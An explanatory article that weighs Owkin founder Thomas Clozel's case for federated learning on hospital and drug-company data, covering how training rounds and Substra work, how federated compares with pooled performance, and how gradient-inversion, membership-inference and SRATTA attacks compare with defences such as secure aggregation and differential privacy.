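# Thomas Clozel's case for federated learning in medical AI

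## How federated learning trains a model across hospitals

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held at several sites, without copying the data to one place. Each site receives the model, trains it on local records, and sends back only a model update, which consists of the changed parameters (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts). Thomas Clozel, a physician who runs the AI company Owkin, has publicly argued since the late 2010s that hospitals and drug companies can use this method to train AI on patient records.

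Clozel was formerly an assistant professor of clinical onco-haematology, the care of cancers and blood diseases, at Hôpital Henri Mondor in Paris, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Thomas Clozel*. He founded Owkin in 2016 with Gilles Wainrib, whom Owkin describes as a pioneer of machine learning in biology. Clozel explained the company's business model around the start of June 2020 in AlleyWatch's *Owkin Raises $25M to Enhance Medical Research Machine Learning and Collaboration*. Hospitals used Owkin's platform for free and worked with the company on models, while drug companies paid to license algorithms that make predictions about drugs on the market or in development. Clozel therefore argues as an interested party, since what Owkin sold to drug companies depended on hospitals letting its models train on their data. Drug companies are still the customers, but the product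 is now K Pro, a software agent that Owkin's *About us* page calls an "AI scientist". Sanofi's five-year licence dates from June 2026, according to MyPharma Editions' *Owkin va développer des agents IA dans le cadre d’une collaboration pluriannuelle* (2026), and a press release that September, *Owkin to License K Pro and Multimodal Data to Servier* (2026), added a second drug maker. The *About us* page credits K Pro partly to a network of patient data and does not mention federated learning, though Owkin's *Federated Learning* page still promotes the method.

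### What pooling the records would take

Many organisations produce health data, and none holds most of it. In the slide talk *Federated Learning at Owkin*, the company's head of strategy, Lehár (2023), contrasted this with mobile-phone data, saying that hospitals, companies and devices each generate a share of health data and no one has a natural monopoly. Collecting the data is expensive, and the academics, start-ups and drug companies that want it compete with one another, so every holder has a reason not to share.

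A model trained only on one hospital's patients will suit those patients. Romain Goussault, a product manager at Owkin, gave an example in a company press release (Owkin, 2021). If Nantes University Hospital trained a model to tell moles from skin tumours using only patients from Nantes, the model would miss many lighter and darker skin types and do badly elsewhere.

The usual remedy is pooled, or centralised, training, in which the hospitals copy their records to one place and the model trains on all of them. Galtier and Meadon, two Owkin employees writing for the OECD around the end of 2022, say that hospitals often have to upload private data to a cloud service, share them with other parties and move very large files. The hospitals also need legal permission. According to Lehár's slides, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, requires a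 legal basis or the patient's consent, a specific purpose, and a chance for the patient to opt out. The hospitals must also trust the host, because the safety of a copy on somebody else's server depends on that party's security and good faith. Galtier and Meadon point out that a single break-in can affect the whole dataset.

Federated learning removes the need to copy hospitals' data to a single host, but preparing the data is still tedious. One hospital's scans and laboratory results rarely come in the same format as another's. In *Substra*, the white paper on Owkin's federated learning software, Galtier and Marini (2019) leave users to agree on a common format and to make data and algorithms compatible by hand.

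### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds. In each round, the hospitals and the aggregator (the party that combines the sites' updates into one model) do the following:

1. The aggregator sends every hospital the same model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients, on its own computers. The software works out a gradient, the list of numbers saying how each parameter should change to reduce the error on those records, and adjusts the parameters a little accordingly. It does this many times.
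3. Each hospital sends its model update to the aggregator. In Owkin's description the update consists of the new parameters; other systems send gradients.
4. The aggregator averages the updates into a single model.
5. The aggregator sends the averaged model back to the hospitals, and the next round starts from there.

Sebastian Schwarz, who managed product strategy at Owkin, described this cycle in the company's October 2021 press release, which gives the number of repeats as about 20. In that account, the aggregator can be one of the participating centres or Owkin itself. In FLIP, a platform documented in the London AI Centre's *Federated Learning Nodes*, hospitals also train locally while a server in a central cloud hub combines the results. The choice of aggregator matters because whoever does the averaging can see each hospital's update, unless the software adds secure aggregation, a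 cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates.

Schwarz spoke simply of "an averaging". The Vector Institute's *Aggregation Strategies*, a guide from a Canadian AI research institute, names federated averaging, or FedAvg, as one of the earliest ways of doing it and still one of the most widely used. It is a weighted average. In Flower's *FedAvg*, the version in a popular open-source toolkit, a site's weight is by default the number of examples it trained on. For a single parameter and three hospitals:

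new value = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

Here w₁ is the value that the first hospital returns for the parameter and n₁ is its number of patients, and likewise for the other two. Suppose hospitals with 100, 300 and 600 patients return 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. Then:

new value = (100 × 0.2 + 300 × 0.4 + 600 × 0.5) / 1,000 = (20 + 120 + 300) / 1,000 = 0.44

A plain average of the three numbers would be about 0.37. The weighted average is closer to 0.5 because the largest hospital treats 60% of the patients. The aggregator repeats the weighted calculation for every parameter in the model, and there may be millions.

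The weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 come from a comparison with pooled training. If each hospital makes just one adjustment per round, using all its patients at once and the same step size, the weighted average of the three adjusted models is exactly the model that one adjustment on the pooled records would have given. This is because the average error over all 1,000 patients is the weighted average of the three hospitals' average errors, so its gradient is the same weighted average of their gradients.

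Real projects average the hospitals' copies of the model only about 20 times. Twenty small adjustments would hardly train a neural network, so each hospital has to make many between one average and the next. The copies drift apart as each adapts to its own hospital's patients, so the average only approximates what pooled training would have produced. How far it falls short depends a good deal on how much the hospitals' patients and equipment differ.

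Some projects skip the averaging. Galtier and Marini also describe a sequential plan, in which one model is sent from site to site and each site trains it further. The order of the sites is likely to affect the final model.

### Patients' records and chemical libraries

Owkin has offered the same technology to hospitals and drug companies, which have different kinds of information to protect. For hospitals, that information is patient records. Galtier and Marini say Substra was originally designed for an arrangement in which hospitals supply the data and outside researchers or medical AI companies supply the algorithm. The breast cancer study that Owkin (2023) announced follows this arrangement, with the data kept in four French hospitals.

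Drug companies mostly bring chemical data on which molecules they have made and what each one did in laboratory tests. They are rivals with similar collections, and each would like a model trained on everyone's data without revealing its own. Owkin led MELLODDY, a project of ten drug companies, from 2019 to 2022. According to Lehár's slides, the project's shared resource was 10 million annotated small molecules. Partners may also want to keep their research questions secret, so Substra lets them train the lower layers of a neural network together while each keeps its upper layers and what it is trying to predict private.

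Galtier and Marini remark that the tools for protecting privacy and commercial confidentiality are very similar, and that the main difference is how little regulation covers commercial confidentiality. A larger difference for judging Clozel's case is that a leak from a hospital exposes patients who had no part in agreeing to the partners' terms, while a leak from a chemical library costs a company money. Success among drug companies is therefore evidence that rivals can train a useful model together, but only weak evidence that medical records would be safe.

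### Substra and its log

Owkin wrote the open-source software Substra to run these projects. Owkin's *Privacy-preserving machine learning to protect health data* (2021) describes Owkin Connect, a commercial product the company built on Substra. In July 2021 LF AI & Data (2021), the Linux Foundation's organisation for open-source AI, accepted Substra as a project. Owkin remained the main contributor, according to Substra's project page.

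Each partner runs a node, meaning its own computers with the Substra software installed. Galtier and Marini describe the simplest case, a hospital and an AI company. The hospital registers a dataset and states who may use it. The company registers an algorithm and asks to train it on that dataset. If the hospital's permissions allow this, the hospital's node fetches the algorithm, runs it on the records and reports the outcome. The company receives the trained model only if the permissions allow that too.

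An owner can grant two kinds of permission. Permission to process lets a partner have a computation run on something that stays with its owner, and permission to download lets the partner take a copy. Datasets are meant to carry only permission to process. By default, a new model gets only the permissions shared by everything used to make it, so a partner can download the model only if the owners of the data, the algorithm and the starting model all allow it.

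Substra also logs who owns each dataset, algorithm and model, who may use them, which data and node each training task used, and whether the task succeeded. The log identifies each file by a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, so anyone checking later can tell whether the file has changed. A hospital can use the log to see what others have done with its records, and an outside evaluator can use it to trace how a model was produced.

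In the 2019 design, the partners didn't have to trust anyone with this log, because every node held an identical copy on a private blockchain and no partner could alter it alone. As late as January 2023, Jean du Terrail, a machine-learning scientist at Owkin, told VentureBeat that the blockchain made every operation in Substra traceable. The developers have since abandoned it. According to the notice on *hlf-k8s*, Substra's blockchain component, version 0.34.0 was the last to use it, and the developers archived the code in February 2024. The log now sits in one central database, and the developers acknowledge in Substra's documentation that the partners must trust its operator not to tamper with it. The same database also holds the permissions, so this is a real retreat from the original promise, and a hospital joining a Substra network today should ask who runs the database.

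### What leaves the hospital

In a project on Substra, the following can leave a hospital's node:

- model updates, in every round;
- the finished model, if the permissions allow it;
- scores showing how well a model did on the hospital's test data;
- entries for the log, including hashes of the data files but not their contents.

Hospitals keep the scans, microscope slides, laboratory results and clinical notes used in training. Galtier and Marini allow one exception for samples of anonymised data points, which engineers can use while they build a prototype. Galtier and Meadon concede that the parameters exchanged in model updates still contain hidden sensitive information, which an attacker can exploit.

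The records that stay at each hospital are usually pseudonymised before training begins, which means that codes replace names and other direct identifiers. Someone with further information, such as the key to the codes, can still link these records to a person. GDPR does not cover anonymous data, which nobody can reasonably link to a person.

Owkin's publicity has blurred the difference between pseudonymisation and anonymisation. The company's article of February 2021 describes replacing a name with a code as a common way of anonymising data, and VentureBeat reported that du Terrail said pseudonymisation basically removes any personally identifiable information. It does not, because a coded record that still gives a birth date, a rare tumour and the days of treatment may fit only one patient in the region.

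Galtier and Marini tell users to always pseudonymise records before registering them in Substra. They consider anonymisation better still, but often unsuitable for healthcare because doctors may need to find the patient again to treat them. Removing more detail can also make a model less useful. Galtier and Meadon give the example of a model for predicting heart attacks, which would be of little clinical use without patients' sex or dates of birth. So a hospital's records in a federated project will normally be pseudonymised, and GDPR applies to them even while they stay on the hospital's own servers.

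## Clozel's argument for training without pooling patient data

Since at least 2018, Clozel has argued publicly that patient records should stay at the hospital, and his first argument was privacy. That year he told AlleyWatch that federated learning allows "complete data security and privacy", because Owkin's platform kept data off the cloud. In a 2020 AlleyWatch interview, he accused other companies of scrambling to aggregate sensitive patient data "regardless of consequence" and offered Owkin's method as an alternative with "similar benefits and less risk". He said an algorithm trained this way would perform about as well as one trained on pooled data, while hospitals kept "complete privacy and security".

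The claim of "less risk" is easy to defend because no outside host holds a copy of the data that someone could steal. "Complete privacy" is a much stronger claim, because it would require that nothing leaving the hospital reveals anything about any patient.

### The case in Clozel's words

Clozel gave the fullest version of his argument in December 2020 on Futurized's podcast *AI for Medicine*. He said that American hospitals sell patient data and that people defend the sales by saying the data are anonymous. Clozel replied that a record containing a genome can never be perfectly anonymous, because so many people have sent their DNA to consumer testing firms such as 23andMe that somebody could match the hospital's records to the firms'. That is a good argument against selling genomic records. He also claimed that training inside the hospital's firewall carries no risk of re-identification.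 That claim is too strong, because model updates contain hidden sensitive information, as Galtier and Meadon concede. He also called the method a "privacy preserving approach", which is easier to defend.

He also wants models to learn from more varied patients. On the podcast he complained that anyone can build a model that works on their own data but fails on everyone else's. In a January 2024 article for the World Economic Forum, *5 ways pharma can safely leverage AI for drug discovery and development*, he wrote that medical AI needs real patients' data from more places. He thought too many people had started with cell lines, chemical libraries and mice because these were easiest to get. Federated learning helps if a hospital that would refuse to hand over its records will still let a model train on them. In that case, the realistic alternative to a federated model is a model trained on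 fewer hospitals' patients. This is Clozel's strongest point, and it would hold even if federated training did slightly worse than pooled training on the same records.

He applies the same reasoning to drug companies. On the podcast he called their molecule libraries a treasure that they never want to share. He suggested that in Alzheimer's disease, where trials have repeatedly failed, companies unwilling to release raw trial data might still let one model learn from all the failures. When Sanofi invested $180 million in Owkin in November 2021, Clozel said in the announcement that the partners would use federated learning for research collaborations "at a truly unprecedented scale" (Owkin, 2021). In January 2023 he told VentureBeat that he wanted the method "to break competitive and research silos". Other companies have since adopted it. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*,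 an article from April 2026, describes Eli Lilly's TuneLab, which lets other companies use Lilly's models in exchange for letting the models train on their data, and a five-company pilot called FAITE for antibodies and similar drugs.

Clozel's remaining argument is that training a model at the hospital keeps the specialist who built the dataset involved. On the podcast he said that drug companies pay most for millions of routine electronic records, which help them set prices. He thought the smaller research collections were scientifically richer, because a leading specialist has spent perhaps ten years building each one with particular questions in mind. The 2024 article accordingly recommends long partnerships with universities and research hospitals. But a company can work closely with clinicians and still copy their data, so this is more an argument for good partnerships than for federated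 learning.

### Federated against pooled training

Testing Clozel's claim of similar performance requires training two models on the same patients' records, one with the records pooled and one without. Owkin reports no such test in its accounts of its best-known hospital study, which *Nature Medicine* published in January 2023. The study used models to predict from microscope slides how patients with triple-negative breast cancer would respond to chemotherapy given before surgery. This type of cancer lacks the three receptors that many breast cancer drugs act on.

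Owkin counted 650 patients at four cancer centres: Gustave Roussy in Villejuif, Institut Curie in Paris, the Oncopole in Toulouse and Centre Léon Bérard in Lyon. It called the predictions accurate but gave no figure. Owkin's *Breakthrough in medical research published in Nature Medicine* describes federated learning on data from only two hospitals, so probably two hospitals trained the model and the other two tested it. According to that account, predictions from the slides matched those of methods using structured clinical data. Neither account gives a margin of error, or a comparison with a model trained at one hospital or on pooled slides. They show that the method ran on real hospital data, but not how much it raised or lowered accuracy.

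Owkin also called the 2023 study the first time anyone had trained models on slides from several hospitals without the data leaving those hospitals. That is hard to reconcile with the 2020 podcast, where Clozel credited federated learning, along with the hospitals' trust, for Owkin's access to about 3,000 patients with mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. If the 2023 study was the first, Owkin can't have trained its mesothelioma model across several hospitals this way.

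*Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications*, from 2025, used surgical data to compare central training with federated averaging and two variants designed to limit the drift between sites' copies of the model. The score is the chance that a model ranks a patient who had the complication above one who did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For long stays in intensive care, predicted before the operation, central training scored 0.89 and all three federated methods scored 0.87. For sepsis the scores were 0.89 and 0.88, and for prolonged ventilation the best federated method tied with central training at 0.84. The results were similar overall, with central training generally level or ahead by about 0.02 at most.

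### FedECA's near-exact match

Federated and pooled results agree most closely in FedECA, a method that Owkin researchers built for drug trials. Some early trials give every patient the new drug, and the researchers then need comparison patients from elsewhere, known as an external control arm. Nobody assigned those patients at random, so they may be older or sicker. Ogier du Terrail, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2023), in *FedECA*, correct for such differences by weighting. A model estimates p, each patient's probability of receiving the drug given their characteristics, and the weights are:

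treated patient: 1 / p

untreated patient: 1 / (1 − p)

An untreated patient who had an 80% chance of treatment therefore counts 1 / 0.2 = 5 times, because the comparison group has few such patients, while a treated patient with the same chance counts 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times. A Cox model, the standard tool for survival data, then compares the weighted groups and gives a hazard ratio, which for survival is the death rate in one group divided by the rate in the other.

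Both models can work from sums over patients. Each hospital computes its part of a sum and the aggregator adds the parts, which gives the pooled total at every step, so the hospitals' copies of the model stay identical. In 100 simulated datasets, the federated and pooled results differed by no more than 0.2%, and spreading the patients over more centres made no difference. Owkin (2025) reported near-identical federated and pooled results for FedPyDESeq2, a federated tool for finding genes that are more active in one group of samples than another, which it tested on public data for eight cancers, split by region. For statistics of this kind, federated results match pooled ones more closely than Clozel's word "similar" suggests.

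Federated analysis proved harder with real patients. Ogier du Terrail and colleagues linked centres in France, Spain and the United States to compare two chemotherapy regimens for metastatic pancreatic cancer. Patients at the American centre did significantly better than the others on both regimens. The researchers suspected immortal time bias, which arises when a study counts time during which a patient could not have died, because only survivors entered the data. They excluded that centre, which left 378 patients. The hazard ratio was then 0.84 in favour of FOLFIRINOX, with a confidence interval from 0.68 to 1.04, which includes 1 (no difference). An earlier pooled analysis had found 0.77 (0.70 to 0.85). The federated estimate agrees with that result but is much less certain, though it is more precise than an estimate from either remaining centre alone.

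### Ten rivals and a small gain

MELLODDY, which Clozel called a flagship project on the podcast, tested whether rival drug companies gain by training together. *MELLODDY* (2022) reports more than 2.6 billion measurements from over 40,000 laboratory tests on more than 21 million molecules, about twice the number of molecules in Lehár's slides. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes how the companies trained their shared lower layers with secure aggregation. The companies combined gradients after every small batch of data, according to *Paper comment* (2023), a blog post by a former colleague of the project's leader. This kept their copies of the shared layers from diverging between averages.

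All ten companies ended up with better models than they had built alone. The size of the gain depends on the measure. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, gives 4% for models that sort molecules into classes and 2% for models that predict a quantity, and calls the improvements modest. The percentages refer to "relative improvement of proximity to perfection", which presumably means the share of the remaining gap to a perfect score that the federated model closed. The companies' own classifiers had scored between 0.6 and 0.8 out of 1. For one that scored 0.7, the calculation would be:

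0.7 + 0.04 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.712

Another measure, conformal efficiency, is the share of molecules for which a model can give a definite prediction at a chosen level of confidence. *Conformal efficiency as a metric for comparative model assessment befitting federated learning* (2022) reported a median gain of 5.5% partway through the project, and the 2026 review gives 12%. *Paper comment* points out that 5.5% of a million molecules is 55,000, though most of the extra predictions were that a molecule would be inactive. Gains were markedly higher for safety tests and pharmacokinetics (how the body absorbs and clears a drug). Adding more data kept helping, but by less each time.

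The companies never pooled their data, so these figures don't show whether federated learning performs as well as pooling. They do support Clozel's other claim, that rivals who won't share data can still learn from each other. Galtier (2022), in *We are Owkin*, presented MELLODDY as proof that the technology works and listed a bigger network of potential customers among its benefits to Owkin. The project is a slightly awkward example for Clozel, since it trained on chemical libraries, which his 2024 article counts among the data that drug researchers turned to because they were easiest to get.

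### Working with records nobody can see together

Pooling has practical advantages that accuracy scores don't measure. When the American centre's results looked wrong, the FedECA researchers could compare summaries from the three centres but not individual patients' records across them. With pooled records, one analyst could have checked every patient's dates of diagnosis, treatment and death to look for the cause. In a federated project, someone at each hospital has to do that work, and the hospitals have to agree beforehand on what each date means.

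Missing values are also harder to handle without pooling. Ogier du Terrail and colleagues filled the gaps separately at each site, which they acknowledge is suboptimal and may add bias. With pooled data, an analyst can estimate a missing laboratory result from similar patients at every hospital. Pooling also makes it easier to link records. In a federated project, a woman who has surgery at one hospital and chemotherapy at another may appear as two patients unless the hospitals first run a separate matching step.

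Privacy settings can interfere with even simple checks. Laurent, Castagne and colleagues split 315 patients' records across three servers and tried to reproduce 72 descriptive statistics from the centralised data (*Federated Analytics on OMOP-CDM data*, a 2026 poster led by the drug company Roche). Under the default settings, only 44% matched exactly, mainly because the software withheld any subset with fewer than three patients. The test didn't measure how well a model would train, but the result matters for data cleaning because errors often show up as small, unusual groups of patients.

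Running time is a smaller problem. FedECA took an average of 78 minutes on ten simulated centres in the cloud, while the pooled analysis took less than a second. Ogier du Terrail and colleagues think the main bottleneck may still be the non-technical work of setting up a network between real institutions. Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, adds that federated learning can introduce unexpected imbalances in accuracy, so a hospital should check the shared model on its own patients before relying on it.

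### The data Owkin stores

According to *Patient information*, Owkin's current notice to patients, hospitals pseudonymise records before sharing them with Owkin and its partners, and they keep the key to the codes. Owkin stores the data with cloud companies, using servers in Europe for European centres. This is a change from 2018, when a company description in citybizlist said that Owkin "doesn't collect, store or share any patient data" and Clozel's selling point was that the platform kept data off the cloud.

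The change probably began years ago. Clozel praised federated learning in a November 2021 announcement, which also included a promise that Sanofi's money would help Owkin grow "the world's leading histology and genomic cancer database". Histology here means images of tissue under the microscope. The announcement does not specify whether the database would be stored in one place.

MOSAIC is Owkin's best-known dataset. Owkin's 2025 account describes a collaboration with five cancer centres to map the tumours of thousands of patients, using six kinds of data: digital slides, clinical information, DNA sequencing and three types of gene-activity measurement. The patient notice lists MOSAIC among the company's research projects, and in October 2025 Owkin advertised K Pro as giving researchers access to the dataset. Neither the notice nor the advertisement specifies where the data is stored. K Pro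 could in principle send each question to the five centres' servers, but it much more likely uses a copy that Owkin controls.

Researchers have good scientific reasons to hold such data together, since they have to line up six sets of measurements from the same tumour and check them against each other. But Clozel's 2020 contrast between Owkin and companies that aggregate patient data no longer describes Owkin as a whole. A hospital considering an Owkin project should find out whether that project trains models on site or takes a copy of the data.

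### From federated learning to proprietary data

When AlleyWatch asked Clozel in 2020 what set Owkin apart, he named decentralisation, respect for privacy and federated learning. Asked the same question in Pulse 2.0's *Owkin*, an undated interview evidently from 2026, he named large-scale patient data, a focus on the causes of disease, testing in the laboratory and the clinic, and a ten-year head start. He also praised Owkin's "high-value proprietary datasets", with MOSAIC as his example. Federated learning appears only in Pulse 2.0's introduction to the interview.

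Clozel doesn't mention the method in his quoted remarks to Drug Target Review in 2026 either. He argued there that AI models have so far failed to cure cancer because they capture too little of the underlying biology, and that training on patient data would help. In an Owkin statement that January, he said K Pro's agents were trained on patient data from leading hospitals and that the aim was "putting patient data first". He told Pulse 2.0 that drug companies used to buy AI services, but many now have their own AI teams and want tools to use on their own data.

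His view of Owkin's place in the industry has changed less. On the 2020 podcast, he said he wanted to connect hospitals, scientists and drug companies through shared models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in January that he saw Owkin as a central connector between hospitals' patient data and the drug industry, now through AI agents.

Clozel doesn't mention federated learning in these interviews, but Owkin presented its federated learning methods FedECA and FedPyDESeq2 as current research in March 2025. The FedECA team was still revising its paper that September.

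## What shared updates and models can reveal about patients

Clozel's privacy argument depends on records staying inside the hospital. Outside researchers mainly object that model updates and the finished model both carry information about the records used to train them. Aurélien Bellet, who works on federated learning with several French university hospitals, calls it part of the solution but "often not enough to guarantee data confidentiality" in the University of Montpellier's *Toward Better Data Protection*. Owkin itself acknowledged in its February 2021 article that extra safeguards are "key" to making sure that a trained model reveals nothing confidential.

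### How a gradient can contain a record

A very small model shows the problem. It has one linear layer and two inputs, a patient's age and a 1 or 0 for whether the patient smokes. The layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds one more parameter, the bias:

output = w₁ × age + w₂ × smoker + b

During training, the software compares the output with the right answer and works out an error signal, which measures how the error would change if the output rose slightly. The gradient for each weight is the error signal times that weight's input. The bias has no input, so its gradient is just the error signal. For a 63-year-old smoker with an error signal of 0.2:

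gradient for w₁ = 0.2 × 63 = 12.6

gradient for w₂ = 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

gradient for b = 0.2

Anyone who sees these three numbers can recover the patient's record, 63 and 1, by dividing each of the first two by the third.

A second patient, a 40-year-old non-smoker with an error signal of 0.1, has gradients of 4, 0 and 0.1. If the hospital sends only the average over both patients, it sends 8.3, 0.1 and 0.15. The same division then gives about 55.3 and 0.67, which are weighted averages of the two patients' ages and smoking values. The smoker counts twice as much because the smoker's error signal was twice as large.

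Averaging therefore helps, but it doesn't always work. A real first layer may have hundreds of neurons, each with its own weights and bias, and in many networks a neuron activates for only some patients. If only one patient in a batch (the group of records behind a single adjustment) activates a neuron, that neuron's gradients come from that patient alone, and the division again recovers that patient's record. Sending new parameters instead of gradients doesn't solve this. After one adjustment, each parameter has changed by its gradient times a step size, and the step size cancels out in the division.

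### What attackers have recovered

Simple division rarely works on deep networks, so most reconstruction attacks search for the record instead. The attacker guesses a record, computes the gradient it would produce, and keeps changing the guess until that gradient resembles the hospital's. Zhu and colleagues introduced this approach in 2019 and showed that gradients could leak training images under narrow conditions. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the attack worked only on images of up to 64 by 64 pixels.

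Researchers have since extended such attacks to large batches, updates collected over several rounds, and language models, according to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026). Others have questioned how realistic the attacks are. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) found that some relied on strong assumptions and were much weaker without them.

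Hatamizadeh and colleagues simulated nine hospitals training a model on chest X-rays, and repeated the test with photographs of the retina. The aggregator was "honest but curious", meaning that it followed the rules but tried to learn what it could from the updates. Eight hospitals had between 8 and 512 training images each and used batches of four or eight. The ninth had a single image, and the attack recovered a recognisable patient image only from that hospital's updates. It sometimes produced convincing chest X-rays from the other hospitals' updates, but none matched a real one in the training set.

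The researchers concluded that earlier work had "likely exaggerated" the risk. All of them worked for NVIDIA, which makes federated learning software. But they had chosen small batches, which favoured the attacker, so their result is still fairly reassuring for X-rays.

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* after testing a wide range of modern image networks. They also assumed an honest-but-curious aggregator, and they gave it the correct label for every image, which makes reconstruction easier. Even with one image per batch, they judged reconstruction "improbable" in modern, well-tuned systems. Several of the researchers work for Scaleout Systems, another federated learning company.

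Their conclusion doesn't cover an attacker who has already trained a model on similar images. The attacker can use such a model to judge what a plausible image looks like, and an earlier attack, GradViT, used this kind of help to recover images of 224 by 224 pixels. The exception matters for Owkin because it sometimes acts as the aggregator and has large collections of tumour slides.

The evidence on clinical text is more worrying. *Réutilisation de données de santé massives sécurisée par IA*, a doctoral thesis from Rennes, describes a simulated attack that recovered patient identifiers and medical observations at rates of up to 90%. In the attack, called Decepticons, a malicious aggregator sends hospitals a model altered to make their updates leak. That is a much stronger assumption than a merely curious aggregator, and Valadi and colleagues point to research showing that hospitals can detect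 such tampering, though they have to check for it.

Results for images may not apply to tables of clinical data. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that one provider's model weights might expose sensitive information to the other, and the project did not continue.

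### Small batches and trusted partners

Supporters of federated learning can reply that real hospitals use larger batches, adjust the model many times before sending an update, and work with partners they have vetted. The first two points have good experimental support. The third resembles the risk analysis for MELLODDY in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*, which considered only honest-but-curious attackers. The partners had audited the code, and any company that sabotaged the training would also have spoiled its own model.

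But vetting a partner doesn't stop somebody else from breaking into its computers. Owkin's *Defending against attacks on federated learning using secure aggregation* (2023) cited a survey in which 73% of healthcare providers still used outdated IT systems. Small datasets are also common in some of the research that federated learning is meant to help. A hospital may have only a handful of patients with a rare cancer, which gives it a good reason to train with other hospitals but also makes each patient easier to identify.

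### Was this patient in the training data?

Membership inference is a less ambitious attack than reconstruction. The attacker already has someone's record and wants to know whether it was used in training. Models often make smaller errors on records they trained on, especially if they have partly memorised them, so an unusually confident prediction suggests that the record was used. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on people with mesothelioma, finding out that a neighbour's record was in the training set reveals the neighbour's diagnosis.

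The MELLODDY team tested this with molecules and found that an attacker who had one company's update could tell with over 90% accuracy whether the company had trained on a particular compound. A finished model is probably harder to attack, since any one record has less influence on it. But the model is also shared beyond the aggregator, which sees the updates, and a drug company that licenses it may keep it for years. Hatamizadeh and colleagues left membership attacks for future work, so their reassuring result is little evidence about this risk.

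Pooled training has the same weakness. A model trained on pooled records can memorise patients just as well, and an attacker who holds only the finished model may not care how it was trained. Keeping the records at the hospital does nothing about this particular leak. (Whether it makes the model itself personal data is a legal question.)

### Secure aggregation and SRATTA

Secure aggregation hides each hospital's update by adding random masks to it. In a common version, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 2, 4 and 5 for some parameter. A and B share the number 10, A and C share 7, and B and C share 3. They send:

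A: 2 + 10 + 7 = 19

B: 4 − 10 + 3 = −3

C: 5 − 7 − 3 = −5

The aggregator adds these and gets 11, which is also 2 + 4 + 5. The masks cancel, so the method itself doesn't reduce accuracy. It does require more computing time and communication, and it makes a faulty or malicious update harder to spot. MELLODDY's partners added a further mask that only they could remove, so the aggregator couldn't read even the total.

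The total can still leak information. GovTech Singapore's *Privacy and Security Controls*, a guide from the Singapore government's technology agency, lists leakage from the final model among the problems that secure aggregation does not solve. Secure aggregation also does not protect two hospitals from each other, because each can subtract its own update from the total to get the other's. A similar subtraction works if one hospital joins or leaves a larger project between rounds, so MELLODDY required every company to take part in every round.

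In *SRATTA*, Owkin researchers Marchand, Loeb and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker who sees only the averaged models can sometimes recover exact records and work out which ones came from the same hospital. The attacker could be the aggregator or any of the participating hospitals. The recovery step uses the division from the two-input example, applied to neurons that only one patient's record activated during a round. If the attacker then recognises one patient and knows where that person was treated, they can tell which hospital the whole group of records came from.

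The team simulated five sites with 100 records each. With no defence, the attack recovered 28% of the records in a public breast cancer dataset and 58% of the images in CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs. The attacker had seen many training runs with different settings, which is normal when researchers are tuning a model. Larger batches and more local adjustments made the attack much less effective, though in tests on pictures of clothing it still recovered over 10%.

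SRATTA also requires the model to begin with a fully connected layer, in which every neuron receives every input. Such networks are common for tables of clinical or genetic data, but many image networks start with a different kind of layer. The attacker must also know the format of the data well enough to recognise a real record.

Marchand and colleagues proposed that each hospital check its own update before sending it and withhold the changes to any neuron that too few of its patients had activated. When they set the limit at four patients, recovery fell to about zero on all four datasets. On the breast cancer data, the model's score fell only from 0.660 to 0.658, even though the hospitals withheld about a quarter of the neuron updates. The researchers acknowledge that they have not formally proved the defence secure, and that it might withhold too much information about unusual patients.

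### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does come with a proof. It limits how much the result of training can depend on any one record. The limit is:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here M is the training procedure, including its deliberate randomness, and D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one patient's record. S is any set of possible results. ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails. Suppose a certain result would lead an insurer to conclude that a patient took part, and that this result has a 10% chance of appearing without the patient's record. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, including the record can raise that chance to at most about 11%. With ε = 1, the limit is about 27%.

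The usual training method caps the influence of each record's gradient and then adds random noise. *Privacy in machine learning* explains that a smaller ε requires more noise, which can make the model less accurate. If each hospital adds the noise before sending its update, patients' records are protected from the aggregator as well as from anyone who receives the finished model. If the aggregator adds the noise, the records are protected only from those recipients, because the aggregator has already seen the original updates. In either case, the protection applies to individual records, so a model can still reveal facts about a hospital's patients as a group.

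Projects disagree about how much this reduces accuracy. Hatamizadeh and colleagues found that noise reduced leakage from the single-image hospital but made the shared model noticeably worse. MELLODDY's partners rejected differential privacy because they considered the loss of accuracy unacceptable. But *Federated learning and differential privacy for medical image analysis* reported results comparable to central training on public tissue slides divided among simulated hospitals. *Privacy-aware multi-institutional time-to-event studies* combined differential privacy with a form of secure aggregation, and its survival analyses were very close or identical to central ones on several benchmark datasets. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a loose enough privacy limit barely reduces accuracy, and noise does less damage when there are more patients to average over. A claim that differential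 privacy has little effect on accuracy therefore means little without the value of ε.

### The defences in Owkin's hospital projects

In the 2021 article, Owkin wrote that secure aggregation and differentially private training "have been implemented" to prevent leaks. Owkin presented both as part of its technology and mentioned an early breast cancer project, but didn't say whether that project used either one. We therefore can't tell from the article which defences protected patients in the breast cancer study Owkin published in 2023.

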